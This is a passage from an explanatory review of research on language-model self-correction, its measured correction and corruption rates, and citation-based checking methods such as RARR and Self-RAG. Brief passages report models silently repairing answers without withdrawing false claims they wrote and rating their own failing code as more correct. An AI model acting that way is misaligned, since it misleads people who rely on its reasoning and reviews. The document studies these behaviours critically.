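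Outside evidence should help more with facts. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* to compare 11 correction methods on seven question sets. They measured how often two of the methods fixed and spoiled answers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reviewer on three difficult sets. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answers its own checking questions, corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the draft to match, corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%.

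Tie and colleagues describe these correction rates as high and the corruption rates as low, but whether they are good enough depends on the starting accuracy. Setting the change in accuracy to zero and solving for *p*₀ gives

$$p_0 = \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

Chain-of-Verification helps only when fewer than 84% of first answers are right, and RARR only when fewer than 91% are. On HotpotQA, one of the three sets, 88% of Claude's first answers were right. At the rates of fixing and spoiling answers measured on that set, Chain-of-Verification would raise Claude's accuracy by only 0.2 points and RARR by about 2. These estimates are rough because the reviewed answers came from several models, and Claude might treat its own differently.

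### Repeated and selective review

If one review helps, a developer may be tempted to run several. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), describe repeated review as a Markov model, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Here an answer is either right or wrong. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability *c*, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability *g*. Accuracy after round *t* + 1 is therefore

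$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1 - g) + (1 - p_t)\,c.$$

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, which happens at *c*/(*c* + *g*), the break-even level above. Writing *p*\* for that level, the accuracy after *t* rounds is

$$p_t = p^* - (1 - c - g)^t\,(p^* - p_0).$$

With the earlier rates of 30% and 4%, *p*\* is 88.2%. The model that starts at 75% rises to 79.5% after one round and 82.5% after two, while the one that starts at 95% falls to 92.7% and then 91.2%. Enough rounds would bring both to about 88%.

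This assumes the rates stay the same in every round, but they may change because the first round is likely to fix the easiest errors and leave the harder ones. Still, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a formula of the same form and reports that curves calculated from a single round closely match measured accuracy over later rounds.

Liu and Meng had models repeatedly review their answers on two mathematics sets and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. The largest gain was 3.4 points, for o3-mini. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points, and GPT-5 lost accuracy.

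Stav and colleagues found gains at corruption rates far above that threshold, but many of their models started with mostly wrong answers. A model with 95% accuracy and a corruption rate of 0.5% needs a correction rate of 9.5% to break even, about the same as a model with 11% accuracy and a corruption rate of 77%.

Changing the prompt can be enough to reduce corruption. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it, its corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The small gain suggests that the prompt prevented damage without helping the model find more errors. Liu and Meng conclude that real gains require a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

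*Confidence v.s. Critique* found that when researchers used prompts or examples to change how a model reviews its answers, the model could get better at keeping right answers but worse at fixing wrong ones, or the reverse. A model told to "check carefully for mistakes" may simply become more willing to change everything. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to review its clues in the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

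Another approach, tested by Chen and colleagues, is to accept a revision only when the model had low confidence in its first answer. This should leave more right answers alone, but it works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, confidence didn't separate them well enough. In models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, review changed so few answers that even a perfect choice of which revisions to accept would have added at most 3.6 points over always or never reviewing.

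Only the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA looked promising. On held-out questions, using a rule chosen in advance to select which answers to review raised its accuracy by just 0.5 points, which was not clearly better than selecting the same number at random. At least for small models, reviewing only when unsure helps less than one might expect.

### Formatting that passes for reasoning

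Even a carefully measured gain may have nothing to do with better reasoning. A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and if it finds none, it usually counts the answer as wrong. Suppose a model works out that the answer is B but reaches its length limit before writing "Answer: B". If the review adds the missing line, the change is scored as a correction, although the model hasn't changed its mind. Likewise, a correct answer can be scored as spoiled when a long review runs out of space before restating it.

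Chen and colleagues separated these cases by splitting the total change in accuracy into three parts:

- changes on questions where the program could read both answers
- gains where only the revised answer was readable
- losses where only the first answer was readable

They then ran a second test to see whether formatting caused the difference. They kept the model's written reasoning as it was, added a short phrase asking for the final answer, and allowed the model to write only one of the option letters. This made every answer readable, both before and after review.

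The results below are for multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Model and test | First answers unreadable | Total change | Change where both were readable | Total change with forced letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
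| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC | 6.3% | −2.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

The largest apparent gain, 14.5 points, shrank to less than one point when only questions where the program could read both answers were counted. For the 2-billion-parameter model on MMLU, an apparent gain of 8 points became a small loss. Forcing the model to give a letter removed most of the difference between the results for all answers and those for readable answers, typically about 71% of it where unreadable answers were common. About 5 points remained for the two larger models on MMLU. Some of that may be real correction, or the added phrase may have helped the models decide.

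Formatting problems can also make review look more harmful than it is. With prompts that often led to cut-off answers, review appeared to lower the 2-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 21.3 points. After Chen and colleagues repaired the prompts and allowed longer answers, the drop was 1.7 points. Some older reports of harm from self-correction may therefore be exaggerated.

Most of these models were small, and all the Qwen models ran without their longer reasoning mode. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models. They found no change where both answers were readable, although total gains reached as much as 27.5 points. But in most of those tests, more than a quarter of the answers were unreadable, so this is weak evidence about how the best current models behave.

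The same problem may affect CorrectBench. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its models averaged only 18.6% before review. GPQA normally gives four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Chain-of-Verification raised the average by 18.9 points and Self-Refine by 22.1, by far their largest gains on any of the seven sets. If CorrectBench kept the four options, a starting score below chance suggests that the scorer failed to recognize many first answers and that review partly repaired their format. Some of the changes that Stav and colleagues counted could also be format repairs, since their table records only whether each answer was right.

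### Reviews that only confirm

Reasoning models often review an answer several times before showing it to the user. Most of the reviews that Kang and colleagues examined only confirmed the existing answer, so a wrong answer can go through several reviews unchanged.

Kang and colleagues found that, for most models, under 2% of reviews corrected a wrong answer. This is a share of all reviews, including those of answers that were already right, and one problem can contribute several reviews, so it does not measure how often wrong answers get corrected. The change in accuracy is easier to interpret. If 80% of a model's first answers are right and reviewing adds 2 percentage points, then the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled equals a tenth of the initially wrong answers. Kang and colleagues measured gains of about this size.

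The researchers used another language model to find the answers within long passages of reasoning, and human readers accepted 94% of the answers it extracted from a sample of 100 passages. They also cut reasoning short at one of these answers and asked the model for its final response, which differed from that answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. The problems were a selected set that the models had solved correctly, so the result shows how firmly models keep right answers, not how they treat wrong ones.

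The models also reviewed their answers more often on the easier problems, where review was less needed, because they gave more candidate answers there than on the harder ones. Kang and colleagues used this finding to save computation by stopping the reasoning after a few plausible answers had appeared. Across the five mathematics sets, this cut reasoning tokens by 24.5%, while accuracy fell by no more than 2.9%.

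## Why models overlook their own mistakes

To correct a wrong answer when reviewing it, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. In the reply about the Velmar Bridge, the model would have to doubt the reply, identify the designer's name, not the year, as the mistake, and replace "Anton Reuss" with "Greta Holm".

### Noticing, locating and repairing

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, an early study by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. It used 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written to five kinds of puzzle. Many of the mistakes were obvious. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. On the four kinds of puzzle that people annotated, readers without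 special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Requiring models to reason about every step also made them flag more solutions that contained no mistake.

In the repair test, a program deleted the faulty step and had PaLM 2 write a different one, then finish the solution from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the program picked the step at random. Knowing where the mistake was helped a good deal, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also never had to reject its own work, since the program had already removed the faulty step.

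Li's mathematics experiment, which found that a stronger model corrected a smaller share of its errors, also tested whether models noticed their errors. Each model judged whether its solution was correct and separately tried to correct it, either without a hint or with a hint it had generated about the error's location. All percentages after the second column are shares of the wrong answers.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers | Noticed | Corrected without hint | Corrected with own hint |
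|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it noticed, which is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get it right without recognising that its first attempt was wrong. GPT-3.5's high score for noticing errors may overstate its ability, since the test covered only wrong answers and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Hints about an error's location made these two models do worse, probably because the models' own hints often pointed to the wrong place. Tyen and colleagues found that hints giving the true location helped.

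Li attributes the stronger model's low correction rate to its remaining errors being deeper. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. A model that rechecks its work can catch an arithmetic slip, but if it misread the question, it will probably misread it again. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's 16.7% correction rate is based on 5 corrections out of 30. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

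### The same error in the user's turn

A model may leave an error alone because it can't recognise or fix it, or because nothing in the text triggers the ability to do so. For example, if the weights link the Velmar Bridge to Reuss and contain nothing about Holm, no prompt will produce the right name. But a model that writes 1 + 1 = 3 and moves on can almost certainly do the sum. The first kind of failure needs more knowledge or an outside check, while better prompts or training might fix the second.

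Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the sentence is part of the user's message, and the model writes a reply. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be lacking the knowledge. The blind spot measures the gap:

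$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The value is 0 if it makes no difference whose turn contains the error, and negative if the model does better with its own errors. If the model never recovers from the user's errors, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0, because the test then gives no evidence of a hidden ability to correct errors.

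The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with an inserted error and 448 solutions with real errors from other language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason, and was 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" doesn't indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to fix these errors. But every item contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

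Some of the gap may arise because, after a model writes "The answer is 3", the most probable continuation is often to end its turn. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to begin a new reply, and adding "Wait" after its own answer likewise makes it keep writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

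Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Developers usually train models on polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words that signal a change of course, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", and the example at the 95th percentile contained only one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

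To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,306 reasoning examples rich in corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the blind spot fell from 97% to 35% on one of the two mathematics sets and from 89% to 21% on the other. The training therefore probably taught a habit of correcting rather than mathematics. Models trained to reason had blind spots close to zero and sometimes negative, which fits this explanation.

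Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when an error appeared in the model's turn and when the same error appeared in the user's turn. The average difference gives a direction that tracks the speaker's role. Shifting the activity along this direction towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally did little. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to trigger correction in a different way.

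### Changing only the label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the role of the speaker more directly, with an explicit request to check the reasoning in every version. The experiment runs as follows:

1. A model reasons through a problem, and a program inserts a false claim into the reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96.
2. The model continues for two turns. The researchers keep only the problems on which it fails to correct the claim.
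3. The program adds a copy of the claim, labelled as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. A baseline version has no copy.
4. The same instruction follows in every version. It tells the model to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result.

The program checked that each copy matched the original claim byte for byte. A judge model then decided whether the response openly identified the claim as wrong. Each of the 12 combinations of model and task had 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a combination's result.

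In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label significantly raised the rate of open correction, and the best label added between 23 and 93 points. The effect remained significant in nine combinations after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The table shows some of these combinations.

| Model and task | Baseline | Best label | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 93.3 |
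| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 70.0% | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), mathematics | 53.3% | 83.3% | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 16.7, not significant |

The effect was weaker in models trained to reason, partly because they already flagged more errors without help. For Qwen3-30B, only the memory label made a significant difference. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim every time in every version, so the label could not increase its rate.

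Repetition alone might explain the gain, since the baseline has no copy of the claim. Chen and colleagues ruled this out for Qwen2.5-72B by placing the second copy inside the model's own reasoning, which raised open correction only from 16.7% to 23.3%. Putting brackets or a neutral tag around the copy, without changing the speaker, raised it to between 33% and 40%. Changing the speaker doesn't fully explain the gain either, since a nonsense tag in a system message reached only 30.0%, compared with 70.0% for a tag that read "memory". The label's meaning seems to matter at least as much as whose turn the claim is in.

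General warnings did not work. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt said that earlier thoughts might contain errors, and to zero when it said that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs a separate object to respond to, and they call this property addressability. The model can write "the memory entry is wrong because 5 × 16 is 80" more easily than it can single out one line of its own reasoning.

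Relabelling did not significantly improve the final answers in the two experiments where Chen and colleagues scored them. In the baseline runs, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer 76.7% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 70.0%, although they openly corrected the false claim in only 16.7% and 0% of runs. They often recomputed the result without mentioning that the claim was wrong. With the memory label, Llama openly rejected the claim in 86.7% of runs but got only 56.7% of final answers right, while with the tool label it rejected the claim in 3.3% of runs and got 86.7% right. None of these changes in final answers was statistically significant, but with 30 problems per setting, only large changes could have reached significance.

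When a model silently recomputes after making an error, that is good evidence that it had the ability to correct the error. Judging by open corrections alone therefore overstates how often a model is misled by its own errors. Open correction still matters for accountability, because someone reading the reasoning behind a silently repaired answer finds a false claim that the model never withdrew and a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

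### Do models defend their own work?

Models might defend what they have written, as people often do. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated their own code as more correct when it appeared in their earlier turn than when the same code arrived in a user's message in a new conversation. The ratings rose most for code that failed its tests, which is where a reviewer is most needed. Telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. The bias was much weaker when the code in the model's turn came from a different model, so the layout of the conversation cannot fully explain it.

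A model that rates its own work generously may still accept a specific correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with writing tasks whose rules a program can check, such as using only capital letters. The program confirmed that a draft broke a rule and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation. Neither model was told that the edit had been verified.

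Authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign across the 85 drafts that authors were more reluctant to accept edits. When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always objected to a flaw in it, and only 1 of 39 rejections was based on a preference for the original. In one case, the edit added a required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme.

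This null result has limits. The fresh readers rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of edits, depending on whose drafts they were judging, while all four author models rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. A lenient author model could therefore look impartial next to a strict reader. The models were also mid-tier, and the rules left little room for taste. The result is still compatible with the blind spot, because the researchers had already found the error and written the repair, so the author model only had to agree. If models struggle mainly with noticing and locating errors, they could miss their own and still accept a good correction.

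A natural remedy is to review a draft in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the same conversation, but not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the same conversation. Even in the new conversation, the model found only 27% of the errors.

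### Errors that the models made themselves

Tests that insert errors into a model's reasoning tend to favour the explanation that the model can catch mistakes but that nothing triggers this ability. When a program writes 5 × 16 = 96 into the reasoning of a model that would normally get 80, the model usually has the knowledge it needs to reject the claim. It may lack that knowledge when it makes the error itself, because the same weights that produced the error have to check it.

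Tsui took errors that models had made in mathematics and factual answers and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The caught errors are ones the models could recognise but had missed in their own text. The models may have missed the rest, roughly nine tenths, because they lacked the knowledge or because they needed a stronger cue than a change of speaker. These rates can't be compared directly with the 64.5% blind spot, which is a ratio of two success rates, but they suggest that moving a natural error into someone else's text would rarely be enough for a model to catch it.

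*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, which solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each flawed solution, and it agreed with a human reader on 28 of the 30 solutions checked. The models showed almost no sign of noticing their errors. At the step where they went wrong, their average stated confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%.

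Theron then cut the solutions off at the faulty step, changed the stated confidence and let the models continue. Another version kept the original confidence and added a sentence saying "Wait" and naming the step that seemed to contain an error. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Confidence set to 95% | Confidence set to 10% | Faulty step named |
|---|---|---|---|
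| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

These results support both explanations. A low number contains no information about the mistake, yet it raised every model's success rate, so the models had some unused ability to repair their mistakes. But even when the text named the faulty step, at least 57% of the continuations failed, although the same model had solved each problem in at least one other attempt. Theron concludes that noticing mistakes is the main bottleneck, which fits the flat confidence. The low success rates after the step was named show that repairing mistakes is also a serious obstacle.

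Doubt also did harm when Theron added it to correct steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer in 81.8% of cases when its stated confidence was 95%, but in only 68.8% when it was 10%. Instructing the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was low increased the loss from 13 to 22.8 points. Theron calculated that, without this instruction, a monitor that flags steps for this model would need to be right about 56% of the time for its warnings to do more good than harm. The model's own stated confidence could not serve as that monitor because it was barely better than chance at separating faulty steps from correct ones.

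## How an answer is tied to its sources

Models often miss errors in their own text, so a review is more likely to find them if it compares the draft with something the model did not write. Evidence-bound generation compares the draft with source documents. Systems search for these documents at different times, but their basic steps are similar.

### From draft to record

Suppose the user also asks what the Velmar Bridge replaced, and the model drafts this answer: "The Velmar Bridge opened in 1931. Anton Reuss designed it. It replaced a ferry and cost less than planned." A system could check the draft as follows:

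1. A language model splits the draft into claims. The last sentence contains two. The model also replaces the pronouns, so that "It replaced a ferry" becomes "The Velmar Bridge replaced a ferry" and makes sense on its own.
2. The system writes a search query for each claim and retrieves passages.
3. A support test compares the claim with the passages. It decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
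4. The system saves the exact location of the passage that settled the matter.
5. The system keeps supported claims and revises contradicted ones. If it finds no evidence either way, it marks the claim as unsupported when the user asked for that information, and drops it otherwise.

The result is a record with one row per claim:

| Claim in the draft | Evidence and location | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
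| The bridge opened in 1931. | Archive page, paragraph 2: "opened to traffic in May 1931" | Supported | Keep |
| Anton Reuss designed it. | Archive page, paragraph 3: "built to the plans of Greta Holm" | Contradicted | Change to Greta Holm |
| It replaced a ferry. | None found | Missing | Mark as unsupported |
| It cost less than planned. | None found | Missing | Drop |

The wording of a search query affects which sources it returns. A search for "Anton Reuss designed the Velmar Bridge" favours pages that repeat the mistake, such as the tourist leaflet, while "Who designed the Velmar Bridge?" doesn't favour any name. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem with the claim that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for the claim itself returned an article that agreed with it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned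 a newer article that said South Carolina had overtaken California.

For the support test, many systems use a natural language inference model, a fairly small network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abdaljalil and colleagues run such a model on every pair of a claim *c* and an evidence sentence *e*, and keep the highest score for each relation:

$$s_{\text{sup}} = \max_j P(\text{supports} \mid c, e_j), \qquad s_{\text{con}} = \max_j P(\text{contradicts} \mid c, e_j).$$

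The claim counts as contradicted if the second score reaches a fixed threshold, and as supported if only the first score does. If neither does, the claim is labeled as missing evidence rather than as weakly supported.

Because the test checks one sentence at a time, it can miss support spread over two. If one sentence dates the bridge to the year after the town hall and another dates the town hall to 1930, neither alone supports dating the bridge to 1931.

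The test also cannot settle a conflict between sources. If the search returns both the archive page and the leaflet, the archive contradicts Reuss and the leaflet contradicts Holm. Under the rule that contradiction overrides support, the system would reject both names. To choose Holm, it needs a rule about which source to trust, such as ranking the archive above tourist material.

The more precisely a citation locates its evidence, the easier it is for the reader to check. A link to a forty-page archive file identifies the source but leaves the reader to search it, while a quoted sentence with a paragraph number takes seconds to check. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on evidence-based text generation. In most of them, citations point to a whole document (43%) or a paragraph (40%), while fewer point to a single sentence (12%)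 or to individual words or tokens (2%).

Interfaces also differ in how they present evidence. Most systems in the survey put a reference directly after the claim. Some include a word-for-word quotation in the answer, and others highlight matching parts of the answer and the source, so that the reader can see at once which words are meant to support which. With quotations, ordinary software can also check whether the quoted words occur in the source.

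Citing exact passages matters even when no fact is in dispute. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* that in law, education and policy, readers who cannot find the passage supporting an interpretation cannot tell what it is based on, or contest it.

### Three orders of work

The bridge example starts from a finished draft, but a system can also bring in the sources earlier. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three orders in which a system can work, each of which makes a different kind of error more likely.

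| Order | What it makes easy | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | One model call produces both the answer and its citations | Leaving out a source that the claim needs |
| Choose evidence first, then write | Every sentence starts from a known passage | Writing faithfully from a poor selection |
| Write first, then find sources | The method works on text from any model | Finding a source that repeats the draft's mistake |

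A model that cites while writing receives numbered passages and, after each statement, adds the numbers of the passages that support it. This is fast, but *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that prompted versions of the method depend on the model following the citation format precisely.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models this way, mostly with 20 documents per question. They knew both the right answer and the documents needed to establish it, so they could distinguish wrong answers from right answers with incomplete citations. One of their questions is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model gives the right date but cites only the second document, the reader has to find out elsewhere that Kinshasa is the capital.

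When a single document contained all the evidence, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited that document in more than 95% of its correct answers. On MuSiQue, where each answer depends on a chain of two to four facts, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents in its correct answers, while Llama-3.3-70B cited only 49.1%. The models tended to cite too few documents. A missing citation is easy to overlook when the answer is correct and the citations it does include are genuine.

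A system that chooses its evidence first writes the answer from its sources, rather than looking for sources to support an answer it has already written. For the bridge, it would select the sentence about Greta Holm and write from that, so it would be unlikely to name Reuss from memory. This method requires several model calls and takes longer. Errors in the selected evidence, such as the leaflet's false credit to Reuss, can also end up in the answer. If the system overlooks the paragraph about the designer, it can't answer that part of the question, even though the search found the page.

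RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) is the classic example of writing first and finding sources afterward. Gao and colleagues built it from Google Search and PaLM, a large language model. PaLM reads a finished text and writes questions that cover each point in it. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages, splits them into four-sentence passages and keeps the most relevant passage. PaLM then compares the answer implied by the draft with the answer implied by the evidence, and makes a small edit to the draft if they differ. The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the text, and it returns the revised text with up to five pieces of evidence.

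Human readers judged that the evidence fully supported 35.4% of the sentences in PaLM's answers to factual questions before editing and 43.4% afterwards. The edits kept the original intent in 90% of the texts. An older editing system reached 48.3% support but kept the intent in only 16%, often because it shortened the text to a single sentence. Gao and colleagues measured both support and intent because a system can easily get a high support score by deleting most of an answer.

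The remaining errors show problems with the order of work. A draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page advertising reruns on MeTV, and the system changed the network to MeTV. In another text, the system corrected Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Because it checked each point separately, it did not detect that the conclusion depended on the number it had changed.

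RARR also tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. Some of these are obvious and need no source, while others are false. Without a status label for each claim, a reader who sees five pieces of evidence below the text may assume they cover all of it.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On FEVER, a large set of factual claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but covered only 27% of the known sources. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the sources. Citing while writing seems to suit a single claim that must be exactly right, while citing afterwards seems to suit a long answer in which every statement needs a source.

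These figures are only a rough guide. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as a combined score that includes the share of known sources found. If that share were the same as the 27% coverage, the score could not exceed 43%, so the two figures must be based on different ways of counting sources. The methods also differed in more than the order in which they wrote and cited. Whatever the order, a system needs good passages to cite, and the most consistent result was that retrieval helped. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing while writing.

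### Training a model to judge its evidence

Systems can also search while writing, although Schreieder and colleagues found this in only 4% of the approaches that use outside evidence. In *Self-RAG*, an influential example, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write short signals between its sentences that indicate whether to search and whether the evidence supports what it wrote.

| Signal | Question it answers | Possible values |
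|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would a search help here? | Yes, no, or continue |
| Relevant | Does this passage help with the question? | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Supported | Does the passage support what the model has just written? | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Useful | Is this a helpful answer? | 1 to 5 |

Asai and colleagues needed many examples of these signals in use. They had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type of signal, then trained a smaller critic model to reproduce its judgements. The critic inserted signals into about 150,000 training texts. A second model learned from these texts to predict the signals along with the ordinary words, so the finished system runs without the critic.

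When the model signals that a search would help, the program retrieves several passages, typically five, and has the model write a separate next sentence for each. It then ranks the candidates by

$$\text{score} = P(\text{sentence}) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}.$$

The first term is the model's probability for the sentence, given the passage and the text so far. Each *s* is the probability the model gives to the best value of a signal, such as "fully supported". The weights are 1 for relevance and support and 0.5 for usefulness, but an operator can change them without retraining the model. A higher weight on support improved the citations but made the text less fluent, because longer, more fluent text tended to contain more claims the sources did not fully support.

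In the bridge example, suppose the archive page leads to the sentence "Greta Holm designed it" and the leaflet leads to "Anton Reuss designed it". Both passages are relevant, and each fully supports its own sentence. If both score 0.9 for relevance, 0.95 for support and 0.8 for usefulness, the signals add 2.25 to each candidate. The choice then depends on the sentence probability, which may well be higher for the more familiar name. The support signal compares a sentence only with its own passage, so it cannot detect that another passage contradicts it.

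The training nevertheless greatly improved the citations. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 70.3% for citation precision, which measures whether cited passages support the text. A Llama 2 chat model of the same size, given retrieved passages but not this training, scored 19.8%. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the system can write statements its citations don't fully support. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still used Self-RAG as a strong system for comparison.

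A signal such as "fully supported" tells a reader what the model decided, but not which words in the passage led to that decision. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, replaced the signals with written reasons. Their model produces three pieces of text before its final answer:

- a judgement of whether the retrieved documents are relevant to the question, with a reason
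- a list of key sentences copied from the documents, each with a reason for citing it
- a short analysis that combines the selected sentences

This is similar to choosing evidence first, except that a single model call does everything. For the bridge, the output would include the sentence about Greta Holm, an explanation that it names the designer, and then the answer. A reader who disagrees with the answer can look at each part in turn.

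GPT-4 wrote 10,000 training examples in this format. Xia and colleagues kept only the 2,000 that had good citation scores and a correct final answer. Comparing a final answer with a known one requires no human reader, but this filter can let through an example that reaches the right answer for a bad reason.

*Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (2024), a preprint, reports that its 13-billion-parameter model got 83.9% of FEVER claims right, compared with 72.1% for Self-RAG and 87.7% for GPT-4 with the same kind of retrieval. Its lead over Self-RAG was much smaller elsewhere, at 2.6 points or less on two sets of short factual questions and about one point for the citations on ASQA. Removing the relevance step lowered the FEVER score to 72.2%, which helps to explain the larger lead there. One possible FEVER verdict is that there is not enough information, and the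 model gives it as soon as it classifies all the documents as irrelevant.

For ordinary questions, the model's instructions are instead to answer from memory if none of the documents is relevant. That may raise the number of correct answers, but in those cases it abandons the rule that every claim needs a source. Asked about the bridge with no useful documents, the model could reply "Anton Reuss" without citing a source.

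### Joining self-reflection and evidence in SRCoT

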